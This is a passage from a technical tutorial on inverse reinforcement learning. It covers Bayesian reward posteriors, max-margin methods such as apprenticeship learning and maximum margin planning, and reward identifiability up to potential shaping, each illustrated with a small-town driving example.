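$$P(\text{actions} \mid R) = \int \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\; p(\pi \mid R)\; d\pi$$

In the version they tested, every policy is a Boltzmann policy whose only unknown parameter is $\beta$, which has a gamma prior. The learner then infers a joint posterior over the reward and $\beta$. They note that other priors would work too, such as one over how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal.

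In the town example, uncertainty about $\beta$ changes the posterior. With $\beta = 1$, ten ring-road trips reduced the probability of "avoids the high street" to 4%. Suppose instead that $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 20. A driver with $\beta = 20$ takes the ring road 86% of the time even for a gain of 0.09, so ten trips in a row could reflect either a strong preference or a slight one that the driver follows reliably. The posterior probability of "avoids the high street" is then 17%.

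The trips are also no longer independent given the reward alone. If a driver chooses a poor route on Monday, a low $\beta$ becomes more likely, which makes a poor choice on Tuesday more likely too. The trips are independent only given both the reward and the policy.

### Acting on the posterior

A posterior over thousands of rewards still has to be turned into an estimate or a plan. For reward learning, the best single estimate depends on how error is measured. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error, which for a guess $x$ is the variance of the reward plus the squared distance from $x$ to the mean. The posterior median minimizes the expected absolute error, because slightly raising a guess that is below the median brings it closer to the true value with probability at least one half.

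Neither argument is about policies, and the median can be a poor choice for apprenticeship. In the earlier example, the three rewards have posterior probabilities of 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46 after one ring-road trip. The high street's reward is −1 with probability 0.34 and otherwise 0, so its median is 0. Each ring-road stretch has a reward of 1 with probability 0.46 and otherwise 0, so its median is also 0. The car park's reward is certain to be 1, so the medians together give "parking only", which is the least probable of the three rewards and the only one under which the high street is the better route.

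For apprenticeship learning, Ramachandran and Amir define policy loss as how much less value a policy achieves than the optimal policy for the true reward. They prove in Theorem 3 that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes the expected policy loss.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the vector of state values is $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The matrix depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so the value in each state is a weighted sum of rewards. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, which gives

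$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s; R)\big] = V^\pi\big(s; \mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

A policy's average value over the posterior on rewards is therefore its value under the average reward. An optimal policy for the average reward maximizes this value in every state. The loss in a state is $V^*(s;R) - V^\pi(s;R)$, and the apprentice's policy affects only the second term, so maximizing the expected value minimizes the expected loss.

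In the town, the mean reward is 1 for the car park, −0.34 for the high street and 0.46 for each ring-road stretch. Under this mean reward, the ring road has a value of 8.08 and the high street 7.79. Averaging each route's value over the three rewards gives the same values. The apprentice should therefore take the ring road. Its expected loss is 0.16, because "parking only" may be the true reward, while the high street's is 0.45.

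The policy loss combines the losses in all the states into one number with a $p$-norm, and Ramachandran and Amir claim the theorem for every $p$. This proof works for $p = 1$, where the losses add up, but the theorem can fail for other values. Suppose there are two junctions and two equally likely rewards. One policy's only losses are 2 at the first junction under one reward and 2 at the second junction under the other. A second policy loses 1.1 at both junctions under either reward. The first policy has the lower total loss, 2 against 2.2. But with the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), its loss is still 2, while the second policy's is only 1.56.

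*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by proving the result for the expected return from a given distribution of starting states. Its version also covers continuous state spaces, as long as returns are bounded. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes expected regret under any given transition probabilities. So if the roads change, an apprentice whose only goal is to maximize expected value can keep the mean reward and plan again.

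This also resolves part of the worry about averages from the first section. In that example, the mean reward was 0.5 for each of two car parks, which couldn't explain why the driver had passed up one worth 0.8 to reach them. The apprentice can still choose well by using the mean reward. The driver knew which of the two was worth 1, but the apprentice would have to guess, and so does better to stop at the one worth 0.8.

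Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean on different grounds. Their example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the first action is optimal everywhere. The learner sees optimal actions in all five states and estimates only the two end rewards, which are restricted to between 0 and 1 and have Gaussian priors centred on their true values. Even so, the posterior mean lies outside the reward optimality region, and the policy that is optimal for it takes the wrong action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, the policy takes the wrong action in two states. The MAP estimate leads to the correct policy with both priors.

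They explain that the mean averages over every reward, including those under which the demonstrator's actions were mistakes. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which guarantees the best result only on average, and only if the posterior is right. Under a Boltzmann likelihood, the demonstrator might well have made a mistake in the leftmost state, and the learner allows for that. But the demonstrator in the example never makes mistakes, so a higher $\beta$ would describe the behaviour better and give less weight to rewards that imply mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean to the MAP estimate because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

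## How do max-margin methods choose one reward?

Max-margin methods search for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a wide gap, without computing a posterior. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the problem has no solution unless the method also fixes the scale of the reward. Ng and Russell cap the size of each reward, and Abbeel and Ng cap the length of the weight vector. Maximum margin planning (MMP) sets the margin in advance and looks for small weights that achieve it.

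### Ng and Russell's linear program

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from the region of rewards that make a known policy optimal, then pick a point in it by linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the problem out in full. With the sign flipped so that larger is better, it is

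$$\max_R\; \sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the optimality inequalities from the first section and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state.

The first sum adds up, over all states, the gap in value between where the demonstrated action leads and where the next-best action leads. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Cevher's *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as a reward that is simple and robust. The minimum in the first sum isn't linear, but the problem becomes a linear program if we add one variable per state and require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps.

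In the small town, the only gap is at the junction. If the driver takes the ring road, the gap is $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 - h - 0.9\,d$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the junction's own reward is always zero, and the solution depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | First ring-road stretch | Second stretch | High street | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 0.9 and 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
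| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small penalty, the program gives parking the most negative reward the limits allow. It does so only because the high street reaches the car park a step sooner, so a negative reward for parking widens the gap, in this case to 3.8. Rewards of 1 for the car park and −1 for the high street seem a more natural explanation, but they give a gap of only 0.1. Maximizing the gap thus amounts to assuming that the demonstrator's choices were clear-cut. Ng and Russell present it as a heuristic, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that they expected other heuristics to be useful too.

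The last row is the degenerate zero reward again. It always satisfies the constraints, so only the objective can exclude it, and a large enough penalty makes it optimal. Zhu and colleagues derive the critical value of $\lambda$ at which this happens. In the town, that value is 1, because one unit of reward in any single place can change the gap by at most 1. They suggest searching for a $\lambda$ just below the critical value, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero. The cap $R_{\max}$ affects only the reward's scale.

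They also tested the program on a 16 by 16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward (1 would mean they were proportional), and its optimal policy matched the true one in 94% of cells. The constraints guarantee that the demonstrated policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the mismatches in the other 6% are presumably ties that the planner broke differently. Ties are possible because the objective adds the gaps together, so a wide gap in one state can make up for no gap in another.

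Such ties matter more if the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities, because a small error can turn a tie into a wrong action. Komanduru and Honorio propose a support vector machine with an L1 penalty instead, and they prove how much data it needs for the demonstrated policy to be optimal under the true transition probabilities. In their experiments, it did better by this standard than the linear program. They also showed that some policies can at best tie with an alternative, in which case no reward achieves a strict margin everywhere. The version in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a target margin of 1 for the demonstrated action in each state but allows shortfalls.

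A more serious limitation is that the linear program requires a complete policy that is exactly optimal. Suppose the driver takes the ring road on some days and the high street on others. If both choices are treated as optimal, the gap must be zero, and any positive penalty then makes the zero reward the best answer. Zhu and colleagues expect this outcome when a demonstrator pursues conflicting subgoals in turn. To avoid it, they split the trajectory wherever the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, but this requires knowing where the changes are.

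### Abbeel and Ng's search for rivals

Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for the case where the learner has only a finite set of trajectories. Abbeel and Ng use a similar step, but they drop the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal and aim for a good policy instead of the right reward. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The algorithm is:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
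2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator's lead over the closest rival so far is as large as possible. Call this lead $t$.
3. If $t \le \epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the list of rivals and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the support vector step from the second section:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu_j + t \ \text{ for every rival } j, \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1$$

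The limit on the length of $w$ makes this a quadratic program rather than a linear one. Step 4 uses ordinary planning to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the current weights. The next weights must then separate the demonstrator from that policy as well.

The algorithm stops when it can no longer find a reward that favours the demonstrator over every rival by more than $\epsilon$. This is a good place to stop because $t$ is also the distance from the demonstrator's feature expectations to the nearest ones that a mixture of the rivals can achieve. A mixture is a policy that picks one rival at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are a weighted average of the rivals', and all such averages form a convex region. Let $\bar\mu$ be the point of this region nearest to $\mu_E$. Weights of length 1 that point from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$ give the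 demonstrator a lead over every rival at least equal to the distance between the two points. No other weights of that length can do better, because the smallest lead over the rivals is at most the lead over $\bar\mu$, which can't exceed the distance. So when $t$ falls to $\epsilon$, some mixture $\tilde\pi$ of the rivals has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's.

The bound from the first section then follows, and it holds for every linear reward at once. For any weights of length at most 1,

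$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| = |w \cdot (\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first step holds because value is linear in the features, and the second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

Suppose the town's driver takes the ring road on 60% of days and the high street on the rest, and the algorithm starts with the high street as its only rival. The first weights favour the ring road and penalize the high street and the car park, which puts the driver 1.26 ahead of the high street. The planner then picks the ring road, which becomes the second rival. The driver's average lies on the line between the two rivals, so the lead drops to zero and the algorithm stops. To match the driver, the apprentice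 chooses a route at random each morning, with a 60% chance of the ring road.

The last step also shows why the algorithm is a poor way to learn the driver's reward. When the lead is zero, any weights that make the two routes tie are optimal, including the zero vector. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward and that its guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. They also suggest that, instead of using the coin, a person can inspect the list of policies and choose one, because for any true weights at least one policy on the list does as well as the demonstrator to within $\epsilon$. With $k$ features, the person needs to look at no more than $k+1$ policies.

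Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

because each new rival shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor until it reaches $\epsilon$. If the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from trajectories, then

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

of them are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Neither formula contains the number of states. The second is cautious, though. For the town's three features, it asks for about 11,500 trips to come within 0.5 of the driver's value with 95% confidence.

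In practice the algorithm needed far fewer trajectories. On the 128 by 128 grids, where 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction, it approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few. A learner that copied the demonstrator in familiar states and acted randomly elsewhere needed many more. Two other learners, which learned one set of action probabilities for each 16 by 16 block, never reached that level because their policies were too simple.

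Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car on a motorway in five styles for two minutes each. The styles included avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic. The learned policies reproduced every style, and the weights mostly made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and 0.23 for the aggressive one. These results are weaker evidence than the grid results because there was no true reward to score against, and the experimenters picked each policy by inspection from 30 rounds of output. The match was also loose in places, as in the aggressive style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

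Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell object to feature matching as a goal. They argue that on real problems, an optimal policy almost never matches the demonstrator's feature totals, because the demonstrator isn't really acting in the learner's MDP and is rarely optimal anyway. The learner must then mix policies, and infinitely many mixtures may match the totals while behaving very differently. For example, a robot that chooses at random between two bad routes can match the demonstrator's totals on average. Their paper, *Learning to Search*, instead scores the route itself.

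### Maximum margin planning

MMP learns a single set of weights from several maps, each with its own start, goal and demonstrated route. The weights can then be used to produce routes on new maps. MMP needs a loss function that measures how far a route $y$ departs from the demonstrated route $y_i$ on map $i$. The loss can be the count of wrongly visited places from the second section, though Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count so that near misses add less to the loss. Any loss works if it is a sum over the states and actions along the route.

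Write $f_i(y)$ for a route's feature totals and $L_i(y)$ for its loss. In its simplest form, MMP solves the quadratic program

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f_i(y_i) + \zeta_i \ge w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \ \text{ for every route } y$$

The required margin equals the loss. A route that strays from the demonstration for one cell must score at least 1 less than the demonstration, and one that strays for eight cells must score at least 8 less. The zero reward scores every route the same, so it can't satisfy these constraints without slack. A single fixed margin would require the same gap for a near-copy of the demonstration as for a route through a lake.

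The slack variables $\zeta_i$ let the demonstration fall short of a margin, with a penalty set by $C$. They are needed because no weights may meet every margin, for instance if the demonstrator was careless or the features leave out something the demonstrator could see. Minimizing $\|w\|$ fixes the scale, since otherwise larger weights could turn any tiny lead into a large one. Engineers can also pull the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero.

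A map has an enormous number of possible routes, and each adds a constraint. But if the demonstration meets its margin against the route with the largest $w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y)$, it meets all the others. At the optimum, each slack variable equals the shortfall against that route, so the slack can move into the objective:

$$c(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \max_y \big[ w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \big] - w \cdot f_i(y_i) \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

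with $\lambda = 1/C$. Each bracket is a hinge loss, zero once every margin is met and growing linearly with the shortfall. It is also never smaller than the loss of the route that the planner would actually choose. That route scores at least as well as the demonstration under $w$, so adding its lead to its loss can only increase the total, and the maximum is at least as large again. Pushing the hinge loss down therefore limits how far the planned route can stray.

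Ratliff and colleagues show that the quadratic program can be written with a number of constraints proportional to the number of state–action pairs, but solving it is still at least as hard as solving an MDP by linear programming. Their alternative uses a fast planner such as A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths. Because the loss is a sum over places, finding the toughest rival is an ordinary planning problem on a map with the loss added to the rewards. Each round of the algorithm plans a route $y_i^*$ on this loss-augmented map for every example, then updates the weights with step size $\alpha$:

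$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \big[f_i(y_i) - f_i(y_i^*)\big] - \lambda w\Big)$$

Each update raises the weights of features with higher totals in the demonstration than in the rival, and lowers the weights of features with higher totals in the rival. This is a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent that also works at the kinks of the hinge loss.

In the town, suppose the driver takes the ring road and the high street has a loss of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. With zero weights, the loss-augmented planner picks the high street. One update with $\alpha = 0.1$ (ignoring the small $\lambda$ term) gives the ring road a lead of 0.44. An ordinary planner would already take the ring road, but the augmented one still picks the high street because 0.44 is less than 0.9. The lead is 0.88 after the second update and 1.32 after the third, when the augmented planner switches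 to the ring road. *Learning to Search* compares this to training with a handicap, which leaves the planner with a margin when the handicap is removed.

With a small constant step, the weights approach the optimum quickly but may only get within a distance that depends on the step size. With steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, they reach the optimum, but more slowly. *(Approximate) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007) extends the theory to generalization and robustness, which matters when exact planning is too slow.

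MMP also has an online version, in which the learner receives one map at a time, plans a route and only then sees the demonstrated one. If some weights $w^*$ would have met every margin, the bound on the total loss over $n$ maps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n L_i \;\le\; \frac{1+\ln n}{\lambda} + n\lambda\|w^*\|^2$$

Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{1+\ln n}\,/\,(\|w^*\|\sqrt n)$ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of $2\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. (The paper leaves out the 2.) This bound grows more slowly than $n$, so going from 100 maps to 10,000 cuts the bound on the average loss by a factor of about 7. The bound is tighter when $\|w^*\|$ is small, which happens when small weights are enough to produce the required margins.

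The theorem assumes only that the features in each state have length at most 1, which isn't enough to guarantee its bound. Suppose every route has 100 cells, and the single feature is 1 on the demonstrated route and −1 everywhere else. A weight of 0.5 meets every margin, so the bound for one map is a total loss of 1. But a learner that starts with a weight of zero has no basis for choosing a route, so it could be wrong in all 100 cells. The argument seems to need a limit on the feature totals of whole routes, since these determine the size of each update.

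### Roads, trees and laser maps

Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMP on a satellite image, using five colour classes and smoothed copies of them as features. They drew one route that kept to the roads and another that stayed hidden among trees. When trained only on the road route, the planner followed roads in a different part of the image, and when trained only on the hidden route, it kept to the trees there. The features and algorithm were the same both times, so the difference in the planner's behaviour came from the demonstration.

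The second test used laser readings from a helicopter, with features such as elevation, reflectance and local shape. The planned routes often matched the demonstrator's on unseen terrain. The routes that differed still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared MMP with two alternatives on the laser data. One was the next-move classifier from the second section, which used the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It got most single moves right, but its paths were poor. Even at 85% accuracy, a classifier with independent errors would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time, and one wrong move can lead somewhere the demonstrator never went. Better features might have helped, though the researchers say they found good ones hard to design. A classifier's features have to capture the distant consequences of each move, which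 a planner computes.

In the other comparison, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The regression's map looked right, but its routes were significantly worse than MMP's. Small errors in relative cost can send a planner the wrong way. The regression had no way to correct these errors, whereas MMP adjusts the costs according to the routes they produce.

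### LEARCH

A linear reward works only as well as its features, and designing them can take much of an engineer's time. *Learning to Search* introduces LEARCH, a family of algorithms that extends MMP to nonlinear cost functions, where a cost is a negative reward. Each round still plans a route on the loss-augmented map. It then labels the feature vectors along the planned route +1, where the cost should rise, and those along the demonstrated route −1, where it should fall. Any standard regression method, such as a small neural network or a regression tree, can learn a function from these labels. LEARCH adds a fraction of this function to the logarithm of the cost. Exponentiating the result keeps every cost positive, as A* requires, and allows much larger differences between low-cost and high-cost terrain. Matching feature totals no longer guarantees equal value once the reward is nonlinear,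 so Abbeel and Ng's bound doesn't carry over.

The wider range of costs can help even with simple features. On a satellite image with only smoothed grey levels as features, linear MMP learned costs so similar that the planner took roughly the shortest path. A version of LEARCH that exponentiates a linear function learned the demonstrated behaviour within six rounds.

Ratliff and colleagues also used LEARCH to make maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot that drove more than 600 km with them in monitored tests. On routes drawn by a team member who hadn't worked on the maps, the average loss was 0.551 for the LEARCH map and 0.675 for a map that engineers had tuned by hand. In field comparisons on two courses, Crusher drove 2–3% farther with the learned maps but incurred 23% less cost on one course and 15% less on the other. These costs came from the robot's onboard perception system,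 which engineers had built over several years to judge terrain risk. The field results therefore show that Crusher drove more safely by that system's standards, but they don't show how closely the learned costs matched the demonstrator's.

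## What does each method recover from the same demonstrations?

The difference is easiest to see in a problem with one unknown. Suppose a driver in the small town parks each day in car park $a$ or car park $b$, and the choice has no later consequences. Let $d$ be the reward of $a$ minus the reward of $b$. An observer wants to infer $d$ from the driver's choices.

The Bayesian learner uses the Boltzmann likelihood with $\beta = 1$, so the driver picks $a$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Its prior gives equal probability to the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The max-margin learner returns the $d$ that minimizes

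$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-y_i d) + 0.05\,d^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the driver chose $a$ on day $i$ and −1 if the driver chose $b$. This is the MMP objective with a single weight, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a loss of 1 for the wrong car park.

| Choices | $d=-2$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Max-margin $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $a$ | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.17 | 1 |
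| Nine $a$, one $b$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Six $a$, four $b$ | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1 |

In the second row, for example, $d = 2$ has likelihood $0.881^9 \times 0.119 = 0.0380$, while $d = 1$ has 0.0160 and $d = 0$ has 0.0010. Dividing each likelihood by their total gives the posterior.

The max-margin answer is the same in every row because of the kink in the hinge loss. With six $a$ and four $b$, the slope of the objective just below $d = 1$ is $-0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = -0.1$, so increasing $d$ lowers the objective. Above 1, the six choices of $a$ have met their margin and add no loss, so the slope jumps to at least 0.5 and the minimum is at the kink. A 9–1 split changes both slopes but not their signs, so the hinge loss recovers which action was chosen more often but not how often.

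Both learners would park in $a$ on all three data sets. If car park $a$ then introduced a charge equivalent to a reward of −0.6, the Bayesian learner would switch to $b$ after six demonstrations of $a$ and four of $b$, because its posterior mean for $d$ is 0.44, which is less than the charge. The max-margin learner, with $d = 1$, would stay with $a$. The Bayesian estimate is only as good as the assumption that $\beta = 1$, but the max-margin estimate has no real connection to the size of the charge, because it depends on the chosen margin. With a margin of 2, $d$ would have been 2 on all three data sets.

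The max-margin answer can depend on how often the driver chooses $a$ if the penalty is heavy enough. If the driver chooses $a$ on a share $p \ge 1/2$ of days, the minimum is at $\min(1, (2p-1)/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every share from 55% upwards gives 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a 60% share gives 0.2 and a 90% share gives 0.8. The ratio between these answers carries some information about the driver, but the penalty sets their scale.

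### What happens as the data grow

Suppose the driver keeps choosing $a$ on 60% of days, and the prior is now continuous and covers all plausible values of $d$. The posterior concentrates on the value at which the model predicts a 60% share:

$$d = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

Its standard deviation is roughly $2/\sqrt n$, or about 0.2 after 100 days and 0.02 after 10,000. The max-margin answer stays at 1.

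The original five-value prior would do worse here because it excludes 0.41. The posterior would concentrate on $d = 0$, which predicts a share of 50% and fits the data better than $d = 1$, which predicts 73%. After 1,000 days, the odds in favour of $d = 0$ would be more than 500 million to one, and the learner would be nearly certain, wrongly, that the driver has no preference.

If the driver instead always chooses $a$, the likelihood keeps rising with $d$, so no finite value fits best. After 1,000 days, values below 5 have lost almost all their probability, while values above 10 remain in nearly the same proportions as in the prior. More days raise both thresholds. The max-margin answer is again 1.

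With three or more options, the hinge loss can fail to identify even the most popular one. Suppose a driver uses three car parks on 40%, 30% and 30% of days. If MMP's loss is 1 for each wrong choice, raising the reward of the most popular car park above the other two by a small amount $t$ lowers the hinge loss by $t$ on 40% of days and raises it by $t$ on the other 60%. The best solution therefore gives all three the same reward, however much data there is. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the most popular car park's reward is higher than each of the others by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$.

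As the third section noted, even unlimited data cannot determine the scale or the overall level of the rewards. Here the choices determine only the product $\beta d$, so a 60% share means $d = 0.41$ if $\beta = 1$ but $d = 0.04$ if $\beta = 10$. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same equivalence between rescaling the reward and rescaling the noise. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that the overall level also cannot be recovered when a learner infers another player's average rewards from softmax choices.

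Each method fills this gap with its own assumptions. If the two rewards have independent normal priors with equal variances, their sum is independent of their difference, so the posterior for the sum equals the prior however long the observer watches. A max-margin method that penalizes the squares of both rewards returns ½ and −½, because these have the smallest sum of squares of any two rewards that differ by 1. The negative reward for $b$ comes from this penalty, and the driver's behaviour is no evidence that $b$ is unpleasant.

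### From single choices to sequences

In a sequential problem, an action's value includes what happens later, so the learner also has to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Let $V(s)$ be the highest $Q^*$ in state $s$, and let the gap $g(s,a) = V(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ be how much the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of the best action. Since $Q^*(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

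$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - g(s,a)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Bajgar and colleagues use this equation, in a slightly different form, to compute rewards from $Q^*$, since each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$. If rewards may depend on the action, $V$ can be any function of the state, and the gaps can be any non-negative numbers with at least one zero in each state.

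A Boltzmann demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*} = e^{\beta V(s)}e^{-\beta g(s,a)}$. The first factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Write $\pi_{\max}(s)$ for the probability of the most common action in $s$. Then

$$g(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_{\max}(s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Unlimited demonstrations in every state therefore determine every gap, if $\beta$ is known, but $V$ can still be anything. Replacing $V$ with $V - \Phi$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, gives a new reward:

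$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

This change is potential shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. It doesn't change any of the gaps, so it doesn't change the demonstrator's choice probabilities. Conversely, two rewards with the same gaps can differ only in $V$, so potential shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity.

In the town, let the potential be 10 on the high street and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 9 to the reward for turning onto the high street at the junction and subtracts 10 for driving along it. The penalty comes a step later, so discounting makes it worth −9 at the junction, which cancels the bonus. An observer can't distinguish a driver with this reward from one who has neither the bonus nor the penalty, however many trips they watch.

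Strictly optimal behaviour reveals much less. It shows only that the gap is zero for the demonstrated action and nonnegative for the others. When the ring road is optimal, the first section's inequality requires only that $r_1 + 0.9r_2$ be at least as large as the other side. If a Boltzmann driver with $\beta = 1$ takes the ring road on 60% of days, the difference between the two sides must be $\ln(1.5)/0.9 \approx 0.45$. The inequality allows half of the reward space, while the equation allows only a hyperplane within it. An imperfect demonstrator can therefore reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, if the learner models the imperfections correctly.

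That example uses rewards that depend only on the state, which rules out some potential shaping, because a shaped reward usually depends on the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition for a related kind of softmax demonstrator. Behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant potential gives a shaping term that depends on the state alone. The town does not meet this condition. Any potential with equal values on the high street and the first ring-road stretch gives such a term, which leaves four of the five state rewards free.

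### What the identifiability theorems establish

The lecture note credits the basic result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of repeated choice. In machine learning, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterizes every reward that fits an entropy-regularized demonstrator, which maximizes reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Like a Boltzmann demonstrator, it picks actions by a softmax, but it values the future assuming it will keep choosing randomly, whereas a Boltzmann demonstrator values the future as if its later choices will be perfect.

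For a fully known policy that gives every action some probability, Cao and colleagues proved that each function $v$ of the state corresponds to exactly one reward:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Counting also explains the amount of ambiguity. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one value of $v$ for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward is also free on state–action pairs that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

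Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the Boltzmann policy of Bayesian IRL leaves the same ambiguity as the entropy-regularized one. The two models can still infer different rewards, because the formula above has $\ln \pi$ where the Boltzmann version has $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\max})$, and potential shaping can't generally remove the difference.

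Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second kind of ambiguity that they call S'-redistribution. Suppose the ring road is closed one time in ten. The learner could subtract 1 from the reward when the car gets through and add 9 when it is diverted. The expected change is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the driver's behaviour stays the same.

For optimal demonstrators, their theorem allows any change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal actions in every state. This includes potential shaping, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, and making bad actions arbitrarily worse. The result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, a driver who always takes the ring road might be indifferent between the routes and break the tie the same way each time.

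Boltzmann and optimal demonstrators also differ when the learner sees trajectories instead of the whole policy. A Boltzmann demonstrator eventually tries every action, so it visits every state it can reach, while an optimal one may never enter large parts of the environment. The rewards there can then vary widely, as long as they aren't high enough to make staying away a mistake.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more favourable case, in which maximum-entropy demonstrators take a fixed number of steps and the transitions are deterministic. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the learner can calculate the differences in total reward between paths from the same start by comparing how often they occur. With enough different paths, the learner can solve for the reward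 of each step.

The time limit makes this possible. Over $T$ steps, potential shaping changes a path's total reward by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the path's first and last states. The totals therefore change by different amounts for paths that end in states with different potentials, which the learner can detect. With no time limit, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the effect disappears.

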